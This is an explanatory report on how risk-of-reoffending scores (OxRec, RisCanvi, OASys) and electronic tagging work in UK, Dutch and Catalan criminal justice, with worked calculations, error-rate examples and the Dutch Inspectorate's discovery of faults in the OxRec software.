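The earlier year was also unusually bad. Without the 38 people released because of the repealed offence, its figure would have been about 220, and the fall would have been 13%. The government had already closed that legal gap, so the absence of such releases in the later year cannot be credited to any tool or check.

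The monthly counts show a more convincing improvement. In *Releases in Error from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026*, an official table published with the review, the average is about 18 errors a month from April to November and 8.5 from December to March. Some of the difference is due to errors being discovered late. Officials first counted 91 errors between April and October, according to TRT World's *UK again mistakenly frees 12 prisoners; two remain at large*, and the later table has 129 for those months. But the year's total rose by only 13 between that table and the July figures, so even if all 13 belonged to the last four months, the average for those months would still be under 12.

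The Ministry of Justice credits this improvement to extra checks and AI tools together, but the timing suggests the checks mattered more. The government tightened release procedures after Kebatu's release, and on 2 December it opened a unit with court experts to answer prisons' urgent questions about warrants. Errors halved that month. The AI tools were still in development or on trial when Owens finished her review in late February, and the ministry said their wider deployment had just begun in April, so the tools can't explain the winter improvement in most prisons.

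There is also more direct evidence for one of the manual checks. In March 2026 the Crown Court began hourly checks for cases in which someone's custodial status had changed, and the government response credits these with preventing ten mistaken releases in a month. The ministry made this count itself and does not explain how it decided that a release would otherwise have gone ahead. Still, ten is a large number when prisons were recording eight to ten errors a month. No similar count exists for the AI tools. Staff might have noticed and forwarded many of the 15 misdirected warrants a day at Wandsworth anyway, so these can't be counted as prevented releases.

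Some manual checks are more useful than others. Staff at Chelmsford told Owens that the new release checklist contained irrelevant questions and caused confusion. She thought the extra sign-offs probably gave false reassurance, because the governors and managers responsible for them are not experts in sentence calculation. According to anecdotal reports, however, the checklist had stopped mistaken releases at two other prisons. The scandal itself may have helped as much as any particular measure by making everyone more careful for a few months, but that effect could fade.

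The staged releases under the Sentencing Act are a much harder test. Staff had until mid-October to recalculate the release date of everyone affected. The National reports that prisons released 1,350 people in the two October stages, and *Hundreds more to walk free in latest phase of prison early* (Lithgow, 2026) puts the November group at about 650. Official data on the number of releases is not due until spring 2027, according to LBC's *Record-high prison recalls after criminals freed early to cut jail overcrowding*.

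Those figures will show only part of the result unless the ministry also starts publishing how many people it holds too long. In the sample of 386, unlawful detention was seven times as common as undetected early release. A prison that keeps people an extra day while someone rechecks the paperwork will have fewer releases in error but will detain more people unlawfully. Owens recommends publishing both figures, and a service that buys a calculator should judge the calculator on both.

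## Estimating the risk of reoffending

A clerk can check a release date against the law and the court's order, but the accuracy of one person's risk score can be judged only from the results for many similar people. Anyone who reads a score in a report therefore needs to know which people it is based on and how often they reoffended.

### How past cases become a score

OxRec, the tool that Dutch probation uses, is a good one to examine because its developers published the formula. In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) built it from Swedish national registers, which they used to follow 47,326 people who left prison between 2001 and 2009. They looked for each person's first new conviction for a violent crime, from homicide to threats. More than 70% of the new violent offences were assaults or robberies, and 1% were homicides.

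The researchers chose which characteristics to test before they analysed the data, because anyone who tests enough of them will always find a few that fit by luck. They gave priority to the characteristics with the most support in earlier research. They then estimated the weights from 37,100 of the people released and tested the finished formula on the other 10,226, who came from different areas.

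The weights show what tends to accompany reoffending, not what causes it. People who had served shorter terms were more likely to reoffend violently, so a short term raises the score. A judge would be misreading the formula to conclude that a longer term would have made someone less dangerous, since people who serve short terms differ from those who serve long ones in many other ways.

### One man's answers in the formula

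Ruben, a fictional prisoner, is about to leave a Dutch prison. His probation officer answers OxRec's thirteen questions about his sex, age, time in prison, present and earlier violent offences, marital status, education, job, income, neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. The program adds up the weights for the answers. Suppose the weights for everything except drug misuse total 0.1. Drug misuse adds 0.4117, which brings his total to 0.5117.

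The Dutch formula appears in a later study by Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*. For a new violent conviction within two years of leaving prison, it is:

risk = 1 − 0.7810^k, where k = exp(0.7644 × (total − 0.0107))

The starting point is 0.7810. In the model, about 78% of people with a total of zero go two years without a new violent conviction. The exponent k adjusts that share for each person. Since exp(x) means 2.718 to the power of x, a higher total makes k larger and leaves a smaller share without a conviction. For Ruben, the steps are:

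1. Subtract 0.0107 from 0.5117, which leaves 0.5010.
2. Multiply by 0.7644, which gives 0.3830.
3. Take exp(0.3830), which makes k about 1.467.
4. Raise 0.7810 to the power of 1.467, which gives 0.696.
5. Subtract 0.696 from 1. The risk is 0.304, or about 30%.

For violent reoffending, the Dutch version classes a risk below 10% as low, 10% to 30% as medium and above 30% as high. Ruben's risk is less than half a percentage point above 30%, so it is classed as high. If his total were 0.03 lower, it would be medium. If the officer had recorded no drug misuse, Ruben's risk would be 23%, and a woman with otherwise identical answers would get 12%.

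The 0.0107 replaces a question about immigrant status. Being an immigrant lowered the Swedish score very slightly, and the Dutch version gives everyone the Swedish average instead. It also treats everyone as having no severe mental illness, such as psychosis, which raised the risk in the Swedish data. If Ruben has such an illness, his 30% is too low, and *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* points out that his officer has nowhere to enter it. People on probation who have not been in prison have their own formula, with a lower starting risk. One of the faults in the Dutch software was that it swapped the two formulas.

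The label depends on cut-offs that somebody chose. In the original Swedish formula, Ruben's total would give a risk of 48%, which would be medium because high began at 50%. The researchers set lower cut-offs for the Netherlands after finding that the Swedish ones did not suit a population with less reoffending. In STATIC-99R, one of the Dutch tools for sexual offences, a risk of 19.6% counts as high. The Dutch software shows only the category for that tool, so an officer who sees "high" from both STATIC-99R and OxRec could easily assume it means the same thing. A report should always give the percentage, the predicted event and the period alongside the label.

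### Fixed history and changing circumstances

Ruben can stop using drugs or find a job, but he can't undo an earlier conviction. Researchers call the first kind of factor dynamic and the second static. The Dutch tools for sexual offences assess them separately. STATIC-99R scores ten static factors, such as earlier convictions or a victim the person did not know. STABLE-2007 covers thirteen dynamic factors, including impulsiveness, loneliness and cooperation with probation staff. ACUTE-2007 covers seven that are more pressing, such as emotional collapse or access to potential victims. Officers start from the STATIC-99R category and move it up a level if the STABLE-2007 result is high or down a level if it is low. They then make a similar adjustment for ACUTE-2007.

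OxRec combines fixed and changeable factors in one number, but no more than four of its factors can change. It also describes the person only as they leave prison. Fazel and colleagues write that it therefore cannot be used to monitor risk in the community, yet Dutch probation also applies it during supervision. If it is repeated, the score may hardly change even when the person's life gets much worse or much better.

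Scores that include changeable factors go out of date. Research has found that updated scores predict imminent reoffending better than initial scores do. Substance use and emotional state need checking more often than circumstances that change more slowly, such as employment.

### Ranking people and getting the percentage right

A score can be accurate in two ways. One is ranking accuracy, which is how well the score places people who reoffend above people who don't. Researchers usually measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.68 means that the score ranks about two in three such pairs correctly.

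A tool is well calibrated if its predicted percentages match how often people reoffend. If 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 of them should reoffend. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated. If a programmer halved every percentage, people's order and the AUC would stay the same, but a judge who relied on the percentages would think everyone was half as likely to reoffend.

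Fazel and colleagues reported OxRec's two-year results for Sweden and the Netherlands, and *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reported them for England.

| People in the test | Violent reoffending within two years | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,226 people leaving prison in Sweden | 21%, counting convictions | 0.76 |
| 9,072 people leaving prison in the Netherlands | 16%, counting convictions | 0.68 |
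| 6,329 people assessed by Dutch probation but not in prison | 11%, counting convictions | 0.68 |
| 1,770 people leaving prison for the Thames Valley in England | 43%, counting convictions and police suspicions | 0.71 |

The Swedish formula ranked people less accurately abroad, but the ranking still worked. Its percentages were far too high in the Netherlands and far too low in England. In both countries the researchers kept the weights and recalibrated the formula by changing the starting risk and scaling the totals. The 0.7810 and the 0.7644 in Ruben's calculation make these adjustments. After recalibration, the overall predictions matched the numbers who reoffended, although the English version still set the risk slightly too high for the safest people and too low for the most dangerous.

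These are careful studies, but OxRec's developers took part in all of them, and the Dutch data are from 2011 and 2012. A more demanding test may follow in England and Wales. *Rethinking how we assess the risk of violent reoffending* (Dickson, 2025) described a plan to test OxRec on a large national sample of people leaving prison and to find out whether information about their education improves its predictions.

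Other tools perform at about the same level. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, report that a review of nine tools used in sentencing found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies with more than 500 people. Tools tend to perform worse when ordinary staff use them. The HCR-20, a widely used assessment of violence risk, scored around 0.70 in small research studies and 0.60 in everyday use in Belgian forensic psychiatry. Very few studies report calibration, which is a serious gap because judges read the percentage.

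Newer machine learning methods might help, but the evidence that they predict crime better than older methods is mixed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi plausibly suggest that this is because the newer methods do best with complicated data such as images or speech, while a criminal record contains only a handful of facts.

### What "high risk" means among 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison and 200 of them will reoffend within two years. A tool correctly flags 70% of those 200 as high risk and correctly clears 70% of the other 800.

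| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 560 | 620 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

In this invented example, only 140 of the 380 people flagged reoffend, or 37%, because people who won't reoffend outnumber those who will by four to one. The numbers are close to those from the Swedish test of OxRec, which flagged 67% of the people who went on to reoffend violently and didn't flag 70% of the rest. Of the people it flagged, 37% reoffended.

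The flag is still informative, because about 10% of people without a flag reoffend and people with one are nearly four times as likely to. If a service has 380 places on a good treatment programme, it will reach many more future offenders by giving the places to flagged people than by choosing people at random. However, any one flagged person will probably not reoffend.

The flag also doesn't show how serious an offence would be, when it would happen, or how much refusing release would achieve. Most prisoners leave eventually, so the board often has to choose between releasing someone this year and next year, and a score for the two years after release doesn't compare those options. The score is even less suited to decisions about a weekend's leave.

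If the base rate is 5%, the same tool flags 35 people who will reoffend and 285 who won't, so 89% of its flags are false. OxRec's high category for violence has a stricter cut-off. Among Dutch prisoners, it included only 6% of those who did not reoffend, but also only 12% of those who did, and 73% of the people in it had no new violent conviction within two years. A judge should not treat Ruben's place in that category as a prediction that he will be violent, or a place in a lower one as an assurance that he won't.

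Fazel and colleagues compare OxRec with risk scores for heart disease, where doctors accept similar odds. A doctor may offer statins to patients with a 10% risk of a heart attack or stroke, even though up to 90% of them would not have had either in that period without the drug. These false positives are tolerable because statins do little harm. OxRec's developers say it has low accuracy for individuals and conclude that it does not justify preventive detention. Offering treatment or housing does less harm when the prediction is wrong, so a much less accurate score can support it.

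### RisCanvi and the Spanish leave table

Catalonia has its own prison service and its own tool, RisCanvi. Staff use it to estimate five risks: self-harm, violence in prison, breaking the terms of the sentence (by not returning from leave, for example), reoffending in general and violent reoffending. They start with a short screening and move to the full version if the result is high. According to infoLibre's *Cuando un algoritmo opaco decide si un preso está listo para reinsertarse*, an opinion piece by the law professor Miquel Julià-Pijoan, the full version uses 43 variables, including mental disorders, lack of money, lack of family support and crime in the family. Sex, age, nationality and legal situation also affect the result.

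The program combines the answers using weighted sums and logistic regression, another standard way of turning characteristics into a probability. It then rates each risk as low, medium or high. The results inform decisions on leave and parole. Staff are free to disagree with them but mostly don't, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

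The audit firm Dribia examined RisCanvi with data from the Catalan prison service. The figures below are for the full version of RisCanvi and come from Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024).

| Risk | AUC | People with the event whom it rated high | People without the event whom it rated high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.80 | 49% | 12% |
| Violence in prison | 0.75 | 56% | 21% |
| Breaking the sentence | 0.64 | 44% | 24% |
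| Reoffending in general | 0.65 | 19% | 6% |
| Violent reoffending | 0.68 | 28% | 10% |

The audit's summary gives no follow-up period, so the last two rows can't be compared directly with OxRec. But they show how much the cut-offs matter. The full version rates only 19% of the people who reoffend as high risk. The short screening rates 60% of them as high risk, but it also wrongly flags 31% of those who don't reoffend. The full version isn't necessarily worse at ranking people, because its threshold for "high" is much stricter.

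The tool is bad at predicting who will break their sentence, which is the risk that matters most for a decision on leave. Dribia puts the base rate at 0.5%, so 50 out of 10,000 people would break their sentence. The full version would rate 22 of them high, along with about 2,360 people who would not break theirs, so more than 99% of its warnings would be false. The screening missed every case. A panel that refuses leave because of a high rating for this risk is therefore almost always refusing someone who would have come back.

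An earlier and more critical audit by Eticas relied on data from 2015. Euronews (2024) reported that Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the tool's developers, objected that RisCanvi had changed substantially since then. Dribia's data are more recent, but even an accurate score is of little use if nobody keeps it up to date. RisCanvi assessments expire after six months, and 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025). The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, but it could have gained more by getting the assessments done on time.

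Julià-Pijoan cites an investigation by the Civio foundation which found that prisons in the rest of Spain still decide on leave using a table of risk factors that has not been substantially updated since the early 1990s. Offending, drug use and the prison population have all changed since then, so the table's weights may no longer fit. A service that still relies on such a table should stop treating its result as a probability until someone has tested it on recent periods of leave.

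### OASys and the prison violence predictor

OASys, the Offender Assessment System used for sentence plans in England and Wales, had at least 76 items when the OxRec team examined it. Dribia quotes an AUC of about 0.75, which would put OASys at the top of the usual range. But Beaudry and colleagues found in 2023 that the published results for OASys and its built-in predictor of violent reoffending showed only how well they ranked people by risk, so a practitioner could not tell whether a group with a predicted risk of 40% reoffended at that rate. Dickson says that staff do not always complete risk assessments thoroughly.

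The prison and probation service plans to replace OASys. The new tool may well be quicker to complete, but the service should publish the tool's calibration, preferably before practitioners start putting its percentages in reports.

The Ministry of Justice also announced an AI tool in 2025 to predict violence inside prisons, so that staff can step in early. It is separate from the predictor in OASys, which concerns offences in the community. If 5% of prisoners became violent and the new tool had the same error rates as RisCanvi, it would flag about seven peaceful prisoners for every violent one. That may be acceptable if an officer responds by talking to the person, but much less so if the prison moves him to another wing and he loses his job or his place on a course. Moving him would also make the tool harder to evaluate, because if he stays calm afterwards, the prison can't tell whether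 it prevented a fight or reacted to a false alarm.

### Scores and human judgement

Dutch probation services adopted risk scores to rely less on gut feeling. Two officers may judge Ruben differently because one found him rude or had a bad week, while a formula gives the same result for the same answers. OxRec also takes only 10 to 15 minutes to complete, whereas a typical risk assessment in forensic psychiatry takes 16 hours of staff time, according to one study. Because OxRec's formula is public, outsiders can recalculate its results, which they can't do with an officer's gut feeling.

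It is less clear whether scores predict reoffending better than people do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed comparisons of algorithms and human judgement, mostly from the United States, and found mixed results. Dutch probation staff heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, but the research doesn't support such a sweeping claim.

One difficulty is comparing people and algorithms fairly. In an experiment, researchers can give both the same short case descriptions, but a real judge also hears the person speak and reads the whole file. Court records do not show what people kept in custody would have done if released, so researchers cannot use them to see when a judge detained someone harmless.

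People who assess risk also have information that a formula lacks. Ruben's officer may know that he has moved away from the friends he used to fight alongside. But she may just as easily give weight to his manner in the interview, which may have little to do with his future behaviour. A score helps if it leads her to rely less on his manner without also leading her to disregard what she knows about his friends, and nobody can assume that it will.

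Better predictions do not guarantee better outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on decisions about pretrial release and sentencing. In 2019, Fazel and colleagues knew of only one randomised trial, in psychiatric outpatients. Adding a structured tool to routine care made no difference to crime overall, and violent crime was worse in the group with the tool. One trial with patients can't show what effect such tools have in prisons, but it counts against the claim that risk scores have been proved to make the public safer.

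### Police records, poverty and sex

A risk score predicts what the authorities record, and many offences go unrecorded. If police patrol one district more heavily than another, residents who behave the same way will have different records. A program trained on those records will then rate people from the first district as more dangerous.

The English OxRec study shows how much the definition of reoffending matters. It counted people suspected of violence by police as well as those convicted, and 43% reoffended, compared with 21% in Sweden, where the researchers counted only convictions. Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap to this definition, because official reoffending rates in the two countries are similar. Counting suspicions picks up violence that never led to a conviction, but it also treats some innocent people as reoffenders. Since neither measure is fully accurate, it would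 be sensible to test a tool against both and to distrust it if the results for some groups differ sharply.

Origin can also enter a score indirectly. In the Netherlands, OxRec doesn't use where people or their parents come from, but it does use income and neighbourhood, which can both stand in for a migration background. Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, warned in 2020 that this could amount to ethnic profiling. The probation organisations judged that there was no discrimination without measuring it. According to the Inspectorate, the Dutch human-rights institute considers using such variables unlawful unless the organisation adds safeguards, and the probation organisations had added none.

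OxRec's own developers found that neighbourhood deprivation contributed less than 1% to the overall score, so the usual defence of such variables, that accuracy requires them, is weak in this case. *Algorithmic determination of recidivism outcomes for improved risk prediction*, a thesis on RisCanvi that used data on about 17,800 people released in Catalonia between 2010 and 2019, also found that some factors outside prisoners' control, or unrelated to criminal behaviour, added nothing to the prediction. A service should remove such factors and then re-estimate the remaining weights, since each weight depends on the others.

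Removing variables does not guarantee equal treatment, so someone also has to count the errors for each group. Dribia did this for RisCanvi and found no serious discriminatory bias by sex, age or nationality in the full version. The short screening was less even, with more mistakes about reoffending by foreigners and more missed risks of self-harm among women, foreigners and people under 30. A prisoner whose risk of self-harm is missed may not get help in time.

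Sex is harder to deal with because it does improve the prediction. The woman with Ruben's answers had a risk of 12%, and a formula that ignored sex would overstate her risk and understate his. But Julià-Pijoan notes that the EU's Court of Justice rejected statistical arguments for charging men and women different insurance premiums, and that the European Court of Human Rights has questioned whether sex can justify different access to prison leave. Using sex may therefore be defensible for deciding whom to offer support, but much harder to defend when a man loses his leave because of it.

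### The individual case and the chance to change

Group figures are defensible as a starting point for predicting whether someone will reoffend. Lawyers often object that a court must judge the person before it and not a group he resembles, but every prediction relies on resemblance. An experienced officer who thinks Ruben will reoffend is also comparing him with people she has known, and her sample is smaller and unrecorded. However, Julià-Pijoan cites the European Court of Human Rights as requiring individual assessment in prison decisions, and a formula with thirteen answers can't provide that. The officer still has to ask how Ruben differs from other people with the same total.

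A more fundamental objection is that a score based mostly on fixed facts gives little credit for rehabilitation. Prison law in much of Europe assumes that people can change and rewards them for trying. The French judge in Marc's case, for example, can shorten his time in prison for serious efforts towards reintegration. Suppose Ruben completes drug treatment and his officer can now answer "no" to the question about drug misuse. His risk falls from 30% to 23%, but his earlier violence will count against him at every future assessment. Even that fall isn't certain, because the Swedish data included past diagnoses, so he might still score as a drug user after he has stopped. Julià-Pijoan complains that all 43 variables in RisCanvi can only make the result worse.

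Leaving history out altogether would be a mistake, because some of the strongest predictors can't be changed, and an officer without a score would look at old convictions too. OxRec's developers would rather use the score to decide who gets help. In the Swedish study, 88% of the people with a risk of 50% or more had been diagnosed with drug or alcohol misuse, which a prison can treat before releasing them. When the score is used this way, it gives people with bad records a better chance, and they aren't harmed by being unable to change those records.

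The fixed part of a score should never be enough to refuse leave or release, because the prisoner could do everything asked of him and still be refused again next year. The officer can prevent this by writing down, next to the percentage, what he has done since the last assessment and which further steps would count in his favour. If she can't name any such step, she is in effect recommending that he stay in prison for his past, for which the court has already sentenced him.

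## Monitoring compliance with court orders

An alert about a broken curfew should be easier to check than a risk score, because it concerns whether someone was at home at nine o'clock. A risk score concerns the next two years, so nobody can check it against the facts when it appears. But monitoring equipment records missing signals, low batteries and locations, and someone still has to find out what caused them.

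### What has to be monitored

A curfew is the easiest condition to check by machine. In the Netherlands, a base station in the home detects by radio whether the person's ankle tag is nearby, according to the Inspectorate of Justice and Security's *Vrijheid aan banden* (2025). For a location ban, the tag uses GPS to record the person's location all day. Probation staff are supposed to choose the least intrusive technology that is sufficient. If the police may have to protect a victim, the forbidden zone normally extends at least five kilometres from the victim's home so that officers have time to get there.

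Appointments and treatment are harder to monitor. A tag can show that someone went to a clinic, but only the therapist knows whether they took part. Staff can check abstinence with occasional tests or with a tag that measures alcohol through the skin around the clock. Under a Dutch bill on these tags, the probation service would decide how to check abstinence unless the judge or prosecutor prescribed one method, according to advice on the bill published in the government gazette *Staatscourant* (2024). The choice matters because a weekly test intrudes far less than continuous measurement.

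England and Wales have added conditions that are even harder to check. *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), a guide by the Howard League, a penal reform charity, lists bans on driving and on going to public events or pubs, available since 2 September 2026. GPS can show that someone crossed town at 30 miles an hour, but not whether they were driving.

### One alert from tag to decision

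Suppose Ruben, the fictional Dutch prisoner, is on conditional release and has to be at his sister's flat from 9 pm to 6 am. Before his release, a specialist probation officer checked whether the flat had electricity and phone reception, whether his sister consented, and whether Ruben could tell the time and keep his electronic tag charged. She then entered his "rules" in the monitoring system. These determine which signals raise an alert, such as a low battery, tampering or absence during the curfew.

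One Tuesday at nine, the base station can't detect Ruben's tag and alerts a 24-hour control room. How quickly staff must react depends on whether the officer gave his case high or low priority at the start. They follow a protocol and phone Ruben, who says his bus has broken down. If he hadn't answered, they could have called probation. If he had entered a forbidden zone, the tag would have vibrated, he would have received a message to leave, and the police might have gone to the victim.

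The next morning the officer asks Ruben for his account and checks it with the bus company. She considers how serious the breach was, whether it put a victim at risk and whether he has been late before. She also discusses her response with a colleague. She accepts his explanation and records why. If he kept coming home late without a good reason, she could warn him, propose different conditions or report him to the prosecution service's central office. That office can call him to a warning interview or seek to revoke his release. In England, someone on a community order could have to go back to court for the same behaviour.

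This chain works with fixed settings and a protocol, so it doesn't need software that learns from data. AI could be added to rank alerts or look for patterns in people's movements. The Council of Europe recommends using AI in electronic monitoring only when strictly necessary and under regular human control.

The police should go to a victim's home even when an alert is unconfirmed, because a wasted journey does little harm. A sanction can wait until the officer has heard the monitored person's explanation. Software that treats an alert as a proven breach applies the same standard of proof to both decisions.

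### How many alerts are real

In an invented example, a service carries out 10,000 person-days of monitoring, which is about 333 people for a month. On 100 of those days, the monitored person breaks a condition. The system detects 95% of these violations and wrongly flags 2% of the other days.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with a violation | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Days without one | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
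| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only about a third of the 293 alerts are real, because breaches are rare. Staff receive about ten alerts a day. If each takes 20 minutes, they spend 98 hours a month on alerts, roughly three quarters of a full-time post, and about two thirds of that time is spent on people who did nothing wrong.

The system could wait ten minutes before raising a curfew alert, in case the signal comes back. If that halved the false alerts and missed three real ones, 92 of the remaining 191 alerts (48%) would be real. That trade-off would be sensible for a curfew, but not for a zone around a victim's home.

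The same figures make automatic sanctions indefensible. Aaron, whose two English sentences add up to 990 days, leaves prison after 330. The National, citing the Institute for Government, a think tank, reports that people released at this point are to wear a tag until three fifths of the way through their sentence. Aaron would therefore wear one for 264 days, until day 594. Even if he never broke a condition, he could expect about five false alerts in that time, with a 90% chance of at least three if they occurred at random.

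If software counted every alert against the three chances that people on licence get before a recall, nine in ten people like Aaron would use up all three without doing anything wrong. In practice, some people would get dozens of false alerts and others none, because poor reception in rural areas can generate them, as one Dutch officer told the inspectors. An officer who sees a long list of alerts should therefore suspect the equipment as well as the person.

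### What the Dutch inspectors found

The Inspectorate interviewed 37 probation staff, examined 34 files and concluded that electronic monitoring was generally good. Fifteen files contained at least one breach, usually because the person came home late or was out of range of the base station. Each of these files showed how the officer responded and why the officer did or didn't impose a sanction.

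The results on how officers handle breaches are encouraging, but the evidence is narrow. Only 11 of the files concerned people on conditional release, and the other 23 concerned suspects released before trial. The inspectors wanted to interview at least ten people who had worn a tag but found only seven, and they left those accounts out of the findings. They also counted breaches rather than alerts, so the report gives no false alarm rate.

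The most worrying weakness is that officers enter many of the system's rules by hand, and no colleague routinely checks them against the conditions in the order. If Ruben's officer forgot to enter his curfew, he could stay out every night without triggering an alert, and his file would show no breaches. Officers can also suppress or delete rules for any client of their organisation. They have to consult a coordinator before suppressing one, and the system records changes, but it doesn't automatically notify a colleague. The Inspectorate recommends automating the entry of rules where possible and having a colleague check changes. A simple program that compared the entered rules with the order would probably prevent more missed cases than a better way of ranking alerts.

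Staff also disagreed about when they may look at a person's movements. Some looked only after a breach, while others also looked when the person missed an appointment or when they had a feeling the person was lying. The probation organisations have since agreed a framework and cover the subject in training. Access to this data needs firm limits, because a GPS tag that a court ordered to keep someone away from one street also records their visits to a doctor or a mosque.

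### When the equipment fails

An outage can leave staff unable to see where any tagged person is. In May 2019 a software update disrupted the data reaching the Dutch control room. The Minister voor Rechtsbescherming (2019), the minister for legal protection, wrote to parliament the next day that nearly all the tags were visible again. Some staff told the Inspectorate that in a long outage it might be desirable to detain certain people until the system works again. Dutch law provides no ground for this if the person has not broken a condition, and the Inspectorate recommended that the government consider creating one.

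The government has not adopted the idea. In the Dutch justice ministry's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), the state secretary wrote that a general power would be hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which permits detention only on listed grounds that do not explicitly include a technical fault. The memo advising him, *Inspectieonderzoek Vrijheid aan banden naar de kwaliteit van elektronische monitoring* (2026), warned of a form of preventive detention. He is still examining whether an exception is possible for people serving a prison sentence imposed by a court, for example on conditional release.

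He also pointed out that tags store location data during an outage, so probation can check for breaches afterwards. That helps with sanctions but doesn't protect a victim while the system is down. Even so, detaining Ruben would punish him for an outage caused by somebody else's software update. The service could instead phone the people it is most worried about, warn victims and ask the police to patrol. It should make those arrangements before an outage happens.

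### What is in use and what is only proposed

In September 2025 the UK government announced £100 million to tag up to 22,000 more offenders and defendants a year. Its press release, *Tens of thousands more to be tagged under biggest ever expansion* (2025), also set out a presumption that everyone leaving prison would wear a tag unless probation staff decided otherwise. If each of the 22,000 wore a tag for six months, the error rates in the example would produce about 118,000 alerts a year, some 80,000 of them false. Handling all the alerts at 20 minutes each would occupy about 25 full-time staff, which the service could find but has to plan for.

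It is unclear how widely staff apply the presumption. The National reports that Nick Timothy, the Conservative justice spokesman, has complained that ministers refuse to say how many of the people released early have been tagged. The ministry could resolve this by publishing the figure.

Restriction zones confine an offender to an area that may be only a few miles wide, whereas the usual location ban keeps him out of one place. According to the government's *World-first crackdown to restrict offenders' freedom and give it back to victims* (2026), victims will have a say in the boundaries, and probation will review each zone at least every three months. The victim can then travel more freely, but the offender may need to leave the zone for a job or a hospital appointment. Officers will have to enter those exceptions correctly, or the system will report him for a permitted trip.

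Remote check-ins are at an earlier stage. An app asks the person for a photograph, and software compares it with one on file and accepts the check-in if the two are similar enough. Jessica Pandian writes in the opinion article *The UK's Sentencing Act Leaves the Door Open for Big Tech* (2026) that face-scanning apps are in a pilot phase in the UK, but she doesn't say where or how many people use them. The Council of Europe wants services to use biometric data in controlled environments to avoid false positives, and a badly lit room at home does not meet that condition. If the software wrongly rejected 1% of photographs and the app asked for ten a day, a person who always complied would fail a check-in about once every ten days.

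Pandian also describes ideas that companies put to ministers in 2025. The charity Foxglove obtained the minutes of a meeting with about 30 firms, where the ideas included tracking devices under the skin, robots to manage prisoners' movement and quantum computing to predict behaviour. At a later event, seven companies made pitches, including one for smell monitors made of synthetic brain cells. These are sales proposals, so a service has no reason to plan around them.

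| Tool or measure | Stage |
|---|---|
| Curfew and GPS tags | In use in the UK and the Netherlands |
| Alcohol tags | In use in the UK since 2020; piloted in the Netherlands |
| Fitting tags before people leave prison | English and Welsh pilot, announced for October 2025 |
| Restriction zones | Legal power since 2 September 2026; launch announced for October |
| Device that warns a victim when the tagged person is near | Dutch pilot |
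| Face-scanning check-ins | In use in the United States; UK pilot reported without details |
| Electronic home detention as a sentence in its own right | Dutch bill |
| Implants, robots and smell monitors | Company proposals |

### Does tagging replace prison or add to it?

Supporters argue that tags keep people out of prison. The Inspectorate makes this point about people released before trial or on conditional release, who might otherwise be in custody. The UK government adds that 62% of people given prison sentences of under 12 months reoffended within a year, a higher rate than for similar people given community sentences. This supports community sentences but doesn't show that tags caused the lower reoffending.

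Critics answer that monitoring widens punishment. Pandian cites American judges who ordered alcohol bracelets for defendants with no alcohol-related charge, and an app that required five random breath tests a day. The Vera Institute, an American research and campaign group, warns that malfunctions can lead to re-arrest. These examples show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Some American firms also charge the people they monitor, which gives the firms a reason to prolong the monitoring.

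Both sides can be right about the same person. If Aaron's release point used to be 40% of his sentence, he would have left prison after 396 days, so the new rules give him 66 more days outside. He is tagged on those days, but he would otherwise have spent them in prison. On the other 198 days, the tag is an extra restriction if he would not have worn one under the old rules. A single mistake could also cancel most of the 66-day gain, because a fixed-term recall for someone with his type of sentence now lasts 56 days, according to the Howard League.

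The Netherlands may also make evading a tag a crime. The government justifies this on Internetconsultatie.nl, its consultation website, by saying that people should respect the authority of the courts. NJCM's *Consultatiereactie wetsvoorstel zelfbevrijding* (2025), a response from a Dutch human-rights lawyers' group, objects that evasion hardly ever happens. The probation service can already report someone who cuts off their tag, and that person can lose their release, so a separate offence would mostly add a second punishment.

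Dutch practice also shows how to limit needless monitoring. Officers had reduced monitoring in 47% of the files the Inspectorate examined, often by ending the curfew. But only 29% of the files contained a written evaluation, and people on conditional release wore a tag for 8.6 months on average. Every tag should have a review date on which the officer either recommends removing it or writes down what it still achieves. Several months without incident aren't enough reason to keep a tag on, because they could also be a reason to remove it.

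## Testing a tool before use and checking it in service

Dutch probation officers used the OxRec reoffending score for seven years before anyone discovered that their software calculated it wrongly. The Inspectorate of Justice and Security found the faults in 2025 by reading the program, and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* on 12 February 2026. Most of the tests a service should run follow from those faults.

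### How the inspectors worked

This was the Inspectorate's first investigation of algorithms. Between January and October 2025, the inspectors listed the seven algorithms that the three probation organisations used. They then examined the four risk tools more closely: OxRec and the three for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Officers have to use these tools, and the results reach the courts.

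The inspectors read research, policies and training material. They interviewed managers, privacy officers, software staff, trainers, outside experts and five officers who use the tools. They also asked for figures on how often officers' final ratings matched the scores. Interviews with five officers can't show how the whole service works, but the most important evidence was OxRec's source code, its design document and the record of every change to the program. The inspectors could compare the code with the formula OxRec's developers had published.

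### Three faults in the program

OxRec has one formula for people leaving prison and another for people who have not been in prison. The software had swapped them, so it set the risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

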